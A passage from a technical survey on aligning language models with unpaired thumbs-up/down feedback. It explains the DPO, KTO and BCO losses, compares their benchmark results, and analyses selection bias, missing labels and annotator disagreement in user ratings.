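*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a fixed reference model. For any reward r, the language model that best meets this goal gives each response the probability π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model, β sets how strongly to penalise moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for r gives β · ln[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x). The first term is the implicit reward, which for a model π_θ in training is r_θ(x, y) = β · ln[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rejected response's reward is subtracted from the chosen one's. Putting the difference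 into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, −ln σ(r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected)). With β at 0.1, a model that makes the chosen response twice as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one half as likely, has implicit rewards of 0.07 and −0.07, and its loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626.

With a single thumb there is no second answer's reward to subtract, so the term in Z(x) stays. An ordinary reward model can give high scores to every answer to an easy question, but a language model can't make all those answers more likely at once, because its probabilities must add up to 1. A method for unpaired thumbs therefore needs another reference point for judging whether an implicit reward is high or low, and KTO and BCO use different ones.

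### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give each labelled response a value between 0 and a fixed maximum. They write r for the log-ratio ln[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], without β in front, and z₀ for the reference point:

value = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up,

value = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down.

The loss is the maximum possible value (λ_D for a thumbs-up, λ_U for a thumbs-down) minus the actual value. If both weights are 1, β is 0.1, r is 5 and z₀ is 2, a thumbs-up has a value of σ(0.3), or about 0.57, and a loss of about 0.43. A thumbs-down on the same response has a loss of about 0.57.

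The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over responses that the model in training would write, which is its KL divergence from the reference model. If training raises r for approved responses but also for everything else, z₀ rises too and the value doesn't improve. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow because it would require generating many new responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and average r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

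The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of thumbs-ups is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of thumbs-downs. With 750 thumbs-ups and 250 thumbs-downs, one could set λ_D to 1 and λ_U to anything from 2 to 3. The researchers base this range on experiments and suggest giving more weight to thumbs-downs where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

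KTO learns little from responses far from the reference point, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. If a response has a thumbs-up but the model has made it so unlikely that β(r − z₀) is −5, it has less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. Under cross-entropy, its influence would nearly double. The flat curve protects KTO from some mistaken labels without the noise-corrected losses that other methods use, but it may also keep KTO from learning difficult but correct labels.

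Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles disagreement between people better than DPO does. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, fitting DPO perfectly multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times more likely than A, the fitted model still favours B. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

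### How much KTO owes to prospect theory

The K and T in KTO stand for Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. In their experiments with monetary gambles, people saw outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra dollar mattered less the further the outcome was from that point, and a loss affected people more than a gain of the same size. For a typical person, the theory gives a gain of $100 a value of 100^0.88, or about 58, and a loss of $100 a value of −2.25 times that, or about −129.

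Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware" losses that measure the implicit reward relative to a reference point, and prove that DPO and the main loss used in RLHF belong to it. In their tests on seven models, two members of the family did at least as well as two methods outside it, though the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. When they replaced the S-shaped curve of KTO's value function with a straight line, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

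The rest of the link between KTO and Kahneman and Tversky's work is an analogy. Kahneman and Tversky measured how people value money, whereas KTO applies a similar curve to a ratio of probabilities that chatbot users never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure how users value responses, and they write that the true function almost certainly differs from the one for gambles. They replaced Kahneman and Tversky's power curve with the logistic function because the power curve made training numerically unstable. Their "human-aware" family of methods doesn't require losses to count more than gains, so belonging to it is weak evidence that a method reflects human psychology.

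KTO also departs from loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, which would give thumbs-downs more weight than thumbs-ups. KTO's default weights treat the two equally, and its recommended range favours thumbs-ups. The experiments support the S-shaped curve only as a way to train language models, and the curve's tolerance of mistaken labels could explain the benefit without any psychology.

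### BCO and its bound

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, by Jung, Han and colleagues at the Korean company Kakao, takes a plainer approach. BCO is the thumbs classifier from the start of this section, with the implicit reward in place of the scoring head's output. It subtracts a constant δ, the reward shift, from each implicit reward and then applies cross-entropy:

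loss = −ln σ(r_θ − δ) for a thumbs-up,

loss = −ln σ(δ − r_θ) for a thumbs-down.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* proves that this loss is always higher than the DPO loss, so pushing it down also pushes down a ceiling on the DPO loss. Take a chosen response with implicit reward r_w and a rejected one with r_l. Let a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l, so that a + b = r_w − r_l whatever δ is. Multiplying out the definition of the logistic function gives

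σ(a) · σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b))),

σ(a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a+b))).

The first denominator contains two extra positive terms, so σ(a)σ(b) < σ(a + b). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln σ(a) − ln σ(b) > −ln σ(a + b).

The left side is the BCO loss for the two responses, and the right side is the DPO loss for the pair.

The gap between them is ln[1 + (e^(−a) + e^(−b)) / (1 + e^(−(a+b)))]. Since a + b doesn't depend on the shift δ, the best δ minimizes e^(−a) + e^(−b). The product of these two terms is fixed at e^(−(a+b)), and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So a must equal b, which means r_w − δ = δ − r_l, and the best δ is (r_w + r_l)/2, the midpoint of the two rewards.

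Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one has −3. The DPO loss is −ln σ(2), or 0.127, and the BCO loss depends on δ:

| δ | Loss on the chosen response | Loss on the rejected response | Total | Gap above DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.049 | 1.362 | 1.235 |
| −1 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.820 | 0.693 |
| −2 (midpoint) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.627 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.693 |

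Without a shift, almost all of the loss comes from the chosen response, because its reward is negative even though it is the better of the two. If training later moves the rewards to 1 and −5, the midpoint stays at −2 and the gap falls to 0.095.

Unpaired data has no pairs whose midpoint BCO could use, so BCO averages the rewards of all thumbs-ups and of all thumbs-downs separately, then uses the point halfway between the two averages. The inequality still holds for any thumbs-up combined with any thumbs-down, but the two may now belong to different prompts. BCO's loss is then an upper bound on the loss for comparing, say, an approved recipe with a rejected tax answer, where the allowance that people make for each prompt no longer cancels. The paper cautions that lowering an upper bound does not always lower the quantity it bounds.

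Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that δ drifts towards the more common label in standard BCO, because the method averages all the rewards in a batch together. If thumbs-ups average 1 and thumbs-downs average −3, the midpoint is −1, but a batch with 90% thumbs-ups has an overall average of 0.6. To correct this, they keep a separate running average for each label.

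The BCO paper argues that KTO's reference point, z₀, limits its training. As a model moves away from its reference model, the average implicit reward tends to fall below zero, but z₀ cannot go negative in KTO. In one of the paper's runs, z₀ dropped to zero early in training and stayed there, and the model trained with KTO remained much closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO or BCO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect z₀ to approach zero when the model has already been fine-tuned on the approved responses, and suggest setting it to zero in that case to save computation.

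### Tests against DPO

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared single labels with pairs and found that single labels did as well or better. They trained Pythia and Llama models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, splitting each pair into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for KTO, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better than DPO on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference.

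They also trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, on UltraFeedback. In one version, KTO saw only one response from each pair:

| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
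| Questions in several languages (TydiQA) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

On a different dataset, OpenAssistant, human judges preferred a KTO-trained Mistral model's response to the dataset's own response 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a DPO-trained model. Each figure comes from 214 comparisons. In another experiment, KTO still beat DPO on Llama 7B after the researchers discarded 90% of the thumbs-ups and raised λ_D to compensate.

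The tests of BCO were less favourable to KTO. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* used Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as judge. On split pairs from UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. BCO was ahead for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

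BCO's best result came from the thumbs made from HelpSteer2's five-point grades. Most of the prompts in that dataset came from real users' conversations. BCO beat DPO on all four models, whereas KTO did so only on the small ones. The paper then trained two models that already followed instructions and scored them on three chat benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | KTO | BCO | BCO's margin over DPO |
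|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 8.17 | 8.24 | 8.32 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.99 | 23.42 | 28.61 | +2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 29.50 | 27.81 | 31.37 | +1.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench | 8.40 | 8.30 | 8.59 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.95 | 28.25 | 30.54 | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 47.82 | 47.76 | 50.60 | +2.78 |

These margins are small. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way, so the intervals for BCO and DPO overlap.

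The comparison may also have been unfair to KTO. The BCO paper used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or lower for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶. However, they mostly used DPO's rate in their own tests, and KTO still did well. On HelpSteer2, where 39% of the labels were thumbs-ups, the BCO paper reports giving KTO's extra weight of 1.58 to the thumbs-downs, which were already the majority, although KTO's own rule would give it to the thumbs-ups. Unless this is a reporting error, it put KTO at a disadvantage.

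The papers also differ on which shape of loss works better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's S-shaped curve with the logarithmic one that BCO uses, the mathematics score fell by 11 points. They kept KTO's reference point, so the logarithmic curve may work well only with BCO's shift. In the BCO paper, cross-entropy without the shift did worse than DPO and behaved much like KTO.

### Split pairs and real button presses

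Almost all of this evidence comes from thumbs made by splitting preference pairs, including Meta's controlled experiment and every comparison in *KTO*. HelpSteer2's thumbs were made from grades, but they are close to split pairs too. A thumbs-up required the top grade, and because tied prompts were left out, at most one response per prompt could have it. Going by the published totals, about 77% of the 7,221 prompts had one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, and the other 23% had two thumbs-downs. On those 23%, DPO still learned to favour the less bad response while BCO learned to avoid both, which might explain some of BCO's advantage.

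Split pairs are easier to learn from than real button presses because the prompt gives no hint about the label. Every prompt has one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, so a model can fit the labels only by finding differences between responses. With real thumbs, it could fit many of the labels by learning which topics people are pleased with. Splitting also removes differences in how strict raters are. A strict rater and a lenient one both give exactly one thumbs-up per pair, while in a product the strict rater might give far fewer. Finally, every response in a split pair has a label, whereas most users of a product never press a button.

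These advantages remain when researchers keep only one response per prompt, as Meta and Ethayarajh and colleagues did. If they randomly choose which response to keep, every prompt still has an even chance of a thumbs-up. Randomly discarding 90% of the thumbs-ups lowers their overall share but removes the same proportion from easy prompts as from hard ones. Such experiments show that a model can learn without seeing two responses side by side, but not how well it learns when approval depends on the prompt and the person. The BCO paper lists the lack of benchmarks with real yes-or-no feedback as its main limitation. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested KTO on reactions inferred from real conversations and got mixed results.

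### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most newer comparisons still use split pairs. *Humanline* (2025) splits preference pairs for KTO and doubles KTO's batch size so that it takes the same number of training steps as DPO. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also splits pairs for KTO to compare five methods on tasks that differ from the training data.

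In one test by Karouzos and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B learned from preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. When supervised fine-tuning had used only Reddit posts, the KTO model's summaries beat the human-written ones 51.1% of the time, against 38.3% for DPO. When fine-tuning had also included news articles, DPO did better, with 68.5% against 55.4% for KTO. The researchers conclude that how a developer adapts a model to a new domain often matters more than the choice between methods such as KTO and DPO.

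When a program can check the answer, each response can be labelled without comparing it to another. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) marks each piece of code as good if it passes its tests and bad if it fails. In one set of results, KTO scored higher than DPO on five of seven measures, but no difference exceeded 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. These labels judge single responses, as thumbs do, but tests apply the same standard every time, while a human rater's standard can vary with mood and differ from other raters'.

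*Bathys* (2026) reports a clearer preference for KTO in training agents that search the web. Its developers trained with both methods on the same pool of successful and failed searches, using single labelled searches for KTO and pairs for DPO. KTO produced the stronger and more stable model, so they used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They point out that the comparison is between two whole recipes, since the data format changed along with the loss. A developer who has only thumbs still faces that choice between recipes, because using DPO would mean building the pairs first.

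## Missing labels: who presses the button

People tend to press a button when an answer has pleased or annoyed them, so the rated responses are not a random sample. If they were, the missing ratings would do little harm, because even 1% of a busy chatbot's traffic is a great deal of data.

Statisticians call labels "missing not at random" when the chance of a label being missing depends on what the label would have been. This happens if unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. The resulting error is a form of selection bias, and a developer can't correct it from a log of visits, because the log doesn't record which of the silent users were unhappy. If daily users rate more often than occasional ones, whatever they think of the answers, the developer can use the log to correct for this by giving occasional users' ratings more weight.

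Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses, and 80% of them satisfy the user. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the chatbot gets 800 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, even though 80% of the responses satisfied the user. Ten times as much traffic would shrink the margin of error, but the share would still be 44%.

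Anyone who knew how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings could correct for the difference. Each thumbs-up stands for 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down for 20 dissatisfied ones, so the corrected totals are 80,000 and 20,000, or 80% satisfied again. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, counts each label as one divided by its chance of being recorded, but those chances are hard to find out.

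### Two observed rates, three unknowns

Write q for the share of satisfied users, r₊ for the share of them who rate, and r₋ for the share of dissatisfied users who rate. The developer can observe only how many responses get each thumb:

share with a thumbs-up = q · r₊,

share with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) · r₋.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many different chatbots would produce the same data:

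| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied who rate | Share of dissatisfied who rate | Thumbs-up, all responses | Thumbs-down, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Even if every user who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was sincere, the counts show only that at least 0.8% of users were satisfied and at least 1% were not, so the satisfied share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%. Statisticians call a quantity like q non-identifiable because no amount of further data of the same kind would determine its value.

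Trends in the thumbs-up share can also mislead. If a redesign makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, a thumbs-up share of 44% rises to 62% even if the answers haven't improved.

### Evidence from songs and films

Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their past ratings. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 experiment on Yahoo's LaunchCast, an online radio service whose listeners could rate songs from 1 to 5. The researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the listeners had already chosen to give to songs in the same set.

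Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer for the random songs. In the study's full group of listeners, about 1,700 ratings were for songs the same person had rated before, and the old and new ratings agreed well, so the gap came mainly from which songs people had rated and not from a change in their standards. Part of the gap reflects what they heard, since listeners could steer their station towards music they liked. But 65% also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% said so of songs that left them neutral.

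*Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) found a similar pattern in film datasets, where people were more likely to select the films they rated highly. This bias makes the catalogue look better than it is, while the bias in the chatbot example makes the product look worse, so a developer can't assume that the bias runs in either direction.

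People who stop using a product are also missing from the data, which makes satisfaction look higher than it is. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates that an assistant with a true satisfaction rate of 60% could score 68% in a survey of its active users. That is about what happens if all 60 satisfied users out of 100 come back but 12 of the 40 dissatisfied ones don't. In a chatbot, annoyed users' readiness to press thumbs-down could partly offset this effect, which would make the total error even harder to guess.

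### Who rates chatbots

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. In the messages themselves, negative sentiment was about seven times as common as positive. Developers have to mention a mistake if they want it fixed, but can move on without comment when they are satisfied. Those whose early messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to return in the following weeks.

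Meta's BlenderBot 3 got far more ratings. According to Xu and colleagues, 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. Users liked 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.2%, so about half of the ratings were positive. Crowdworkers, however, judged 83% of the bot's messages good.

Selection explains only part of that gap. The crowdworkers judged separate samples of liked, disliked and unrated messages, and combining the results suggests that they would have called about 68% of the rated messages good. Users rated 6.8% of the messages that crowdworkers considered bad, but only 3.3% of those they considered good. Selection therefore lowers the figure from 83% to about 68%. The rest of the drop, to around 50%, comes from users and crowdworkers judging the same messages differently.

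Rating habits can also differ between groups of users. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a smaller, earlier trial of the bot in which users liked 4.0% of the largest version's messages. That is nearly twice the later rate, though the model seems to have been the same.

Less is known about who the raters are. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about three quarters of whom had used the thumbs buttons. Some 78% were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had made serious use of AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT. They recruited partly through AI forums and looked for people who had given feedback, so they warn that the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor its raters. Daily users in the sample were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs buttons. Among 78 people who had given no feedback through the interface, the most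 common reason was not knowing that they could.

More than half of the users who gave thumbs ratings said they rated at least every second time they used ChatGPT. The rates in Google's and Meta's logs are far lower, so either these users were unusually keen raters or people overestimate how often they rate. If heavy users do rate more, a reward model will mostly learn their preferences, even if satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to rate.

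### What selection does to a reward model

A reward model scores individual responses, so let q now be the chance that one particular response satisfies its user. The two rating rates may also depend on the response. Among rated responses,

P(up | rated) = q · r₊ / (q · r₊ + (1 − q) · r₋).

Dividing this by the chance of a thumbs-down gives the odds, which are q/(1 − q) times r₊/r₋. The logarithm of the odds is known as the logit, so

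logit P(up | rated) = logit q + ln(r₊/r₋).

A reward model trained on rated responses with the logistic rule learns the left side of the equation, while the developer wants logit q. If satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%, every score is too low by ln 5, or 1.61. A response that satisfies 80% of users should score 1.39 but scores −0.22, which corresponds to the earlier 44%. Rebalancing a dataset produces a shift of the same form, but the developer chose those sampling rates and can subtract the shift afterwards.

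If the ratio r₊/r₋ is the same for every response, the ranking is still correct and only the zero point is wrong. This holds even if some responses attract more ratings of both kinds, because only the ratio enters the formula. A ratio that varies only with the prompt acts like the allowance b(x) in the threshold model. It distorts comparisons between a recipe and a tax answer, but not between two answers to the same tax question.

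When the ratio differs between responses to the same prompt, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose that, of the two answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, A satisfies 80% of readers and B satisfies 70%. Readers who dislike A resent being sent to a pharmacist, and they are five times as likely to rate it as readers who like it. Readers who like B and readers who dislike it are equally likely to rate it. Thumbs-ups then make up 44% of A's ratings and 70% of B's, so the reward model scores B higher.

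This reversal can happen with a factor much smaller than five. The odds of satisfaction are 4 for A and 2.33 for B, so B overtakes A once the ratio r₊/r₋ is more than 1.71 times as high for B as for A. For two responses that satisfy 80% and 78% of users, a factor of 1.13 is enough. Training then raises the probability of the responses whose dissatisfied users are least likely to complain, and collecting more thumbs won't correct this.

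### Counting silence as disapproval

Some developers keep the unrated responses and label them 0, as Meta did when it trained its classifier on hearts. The chance that a response gets a 1 is then q · r₊, the share of users it satisfies times the share of those users who react. The rate at which dissatisfied users react, r₋, has no effect. The ranking is right if satisfied users are equally likely to react to every response. Otherwise the model favors responses that prompt satisfied users to react. A factual answer that satisfies 90% of users, 1% of whom react, gets a 1 in 0.9% of cases. A joke that satisfies 60%, 3% of whom react, gets a 1 in 1.8% of cases and ranks higher.

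A model trained only on rated responses would rank these two correctly if dissatisfied users were as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones in each case. The two practices can therefore fail under different rating patterns, and a developer could train a model each way and examine the responses on which the two models disagree.

Positive-unlabelled learning is a middle course that treats the unlabelled responses as a mixture of good and bad ones and works out what the bad ones are like by subtraction. Suppose that 80% of all responses are good, and that 70% of approved responses mention a source, compared with 60% of all responses. Good responses with a source then make up 56% of the total (0.8 × 70%), which leaves 4% for bad responses with a source. Since bad responses are 20% of the total, a fifth of them mention a source.

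*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same subtraction to the loss of a reward model. Write R for the model's estimated chance that an example is good and η for the share of good examples. The loss is

η · E_good[−ln R] + E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − R)] − η · E_good[−ln(1 − R)],

where E stands for an average over the examples named. The last two terms together replace an average over labelled failures, which the learner doesn't have.

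But someone has to supply η, the satisfaction rate, because thumbs can't reveal it. The 2020 paper set it to 0.5 throughout. In the example above, assuming 50% instead of 80% would raise the implied share of bad responses that mention a source from a fifth to half. The subtraction also assumes that the approved responses are a random sample of the good ones, so it fails when people react more readily to good jokes than to good factual answers.

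*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) combined propensity weighting with positive-unlabelled learning for recommender systems. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tackles the problems those two techniques address, but for chatbots, with a method called ImplicitRM. One small network estimates the chance Y that the user approves of a response, and another estimates the chance T that the user is inclined to act on approval, for example by copying the text. If the user takes no action, the estimated chance that they approved becomes Y(1 − T)/(1 − YT). When Y is 0.8, this estimate stays at about 0.80 if T is 0.01 but falls to 0.29 if T is 0.9.

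The paper tested this by hiding labels in three public datasets. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ImplicitRM with a fixed chance of acting | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

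On UltraFeedback, the advantage over counting silence as disapproval was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users gave feedback and 0.10 when 90% did. Real thumbs data is much sparser than in either case.

The paper proves that its training objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated chances of approval and action are already correct. The labels can't guarantee this because they depend only on the product of Y and T, so the two networks would fit them equally well if swapped. Something besides the labels must have distinguished the networks in these tests, perhaps their starting values or the way the researchers simulated the missing feedback, and it might not do so in a real product.

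### Correcting the average with outside knowledge

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco (2026), addresses the simpler task of estimating a chatbot's overall satisfaction rate. It fills in the missing third piece of information with an assumption about how often people rate.

The researchers started with 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback and counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the prompts by topic and dropped the 49% of responses whose prompts fitted no group. Of the 10,232 that remained, 62.5% were satisfactory. They then simulated users who, when they rated, always gave a thumbs-up if satisfied and a thumbs-down if dissatisfied. In each of 18 topics, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users rated, and the rate for dissatisfied users was that percentage multiplied by a random factor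 between 1 and a set maximum.

The table gives the error of three estimates in percentage points. The second weights each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of thumbs. The third also starts from loose assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so.

| Maximum factor | Plain average of thumbs | Reweighted by topic | With assumed rating rates |
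|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The corrected estimate stays within 4 to 13 points of the true value. The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the 25 looks like a typo for the 2.5 in the results. When how often people rate differs only between topics, as in the first row, reweighting by topic is almost exact, and the corrected estimate's assumptions make it less accurate than the plain average.

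With a maximum factor of 10, four other statistical models that lacked the assumptions misestimated satisfaction by 22 to 33 points. One gave an estimate of 85%, and the other three gave estimates between 30% and 37%, because they filled in the missing equation in different ways. Some of these models fitted the observed thumbs about as well as the successful one, so a good fit does not indicate that the satisfaction estimate is right.

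The test conditions favored the method. Simulated rating rates for satisfied users were spread evenly from 2% to 12%, so they averaged exactly the 7% that the method assumed. When the maximum factor was 10, about one in six responses was rated, many times the rate in Google's logs. Even so, the estimate was imprecise. Its 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations but was typically 40 points wide.

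For an operator without such well-matched assumptions, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving them from the product's own counts by provisionally supposing that half of all users are satisfied. For the chatbot with 0.8% thumbs-ups and 1.0% thumbs-downs, that gives a rating rate of 1.6% for satisfied users and makes dissatisfied users 1.25 times as likely to rate. The true values are 1% and 5 times. Combined with the counts, these assumptions simply return the provisional guess of 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular, because the assumptions are loose and cover a range of plausible satisfaction rates. But the assumptions would still pull the estimate towards 50% when the true rate is 80%.

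The paper's own evidence for the correction comes entirely from simulated users, but it also cites a working product whose estimated quality was 34% from the raw thumbs and 83% after correction. Those figures come from the company's own filing, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. The filing is a defensive publication, which companies use to stop others from patenting an idea.

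### Asking instead of waiting

A developer can estimate the satisfaction rate by collecting opinions on a random sample of responses. If 80% of 400 opinions are favorable, the standard error is 2 points. Dividing the observed thumbs-up rate of 0.8% by 80% gives an average rating rate of 1% for satisfied users, and dividing the observed thumbs-down rate of 1.0% by 20% gives 5% for dissatisfied users. Training a reward model requires knowing how these rates vary between kinds of response, which would take much larger samples to estimate.

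Asking users directly gets more answers than leaving a button on the screen, but many still don't answer. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa that asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users gave one in 43% of conversations that lasted at least three turns, and 40% of those scores were a 5. If users had scored all of these conversations, the share of 5s could have been anywhere from 17% to 74%. In video recommendation, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found answers extremely sparse even though its questionnaire took a single click.

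Paid annotators can judge every response in the sample, so none is left unlabeled. But they can only guess whether an answer satisfied the person who asked. When crowdworkers reviewed BlenderBot 3 messages that users had disliked, they rated about half of them as good.

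## Wrong labels: error, disagreement and bad faith

Users of BlenderBot 3 often disliked messages that crowdworkers considered good. When this happens, the user may have pressed the wrong button, the crowdworker may have missed a mistake, or the two may want different things from a chatbot. The reward model receives a 0 in every case. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides the true label, such as a lapse of attention or an unclear instruction. It argues that developers should keep and study disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

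### How often people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual verdicts behind two datasets, including verdicts missing from the published version of HelpSteer2. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives figures for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Of the four datasets, HealthBench is the closest to thumbs data.

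| Dataset | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Pairs, four annotators each | Opposing preferences on 39% of pairs, weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering | Grades, converted to preferences | Opposing preferences on 24% of pairs, weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HH-RLHF | Pairs | 63% agreement between researchers and annotators |
| HealthBench | Single answers against a criterion | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases |

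These figures are low, given that two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Medical training and a written criterion together removed only about a third of that disagreement.

### Why labels go wrong

*Aligning to Illusions* tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty online participants picked the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the other one before asking for reasons. Some participants then defended the response they had rejected. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Haste and inattention probably explain part of these results,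 but some people may never have had a firm preference.

Some labeling mistakes can be detected in the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes a preference pair if the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, because the two labels contradict each other. It keeps pairs on which annotators disagree only about how bad the rejected response was. Thumbs data can't be checked this way because a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes with no second label to compare it with.

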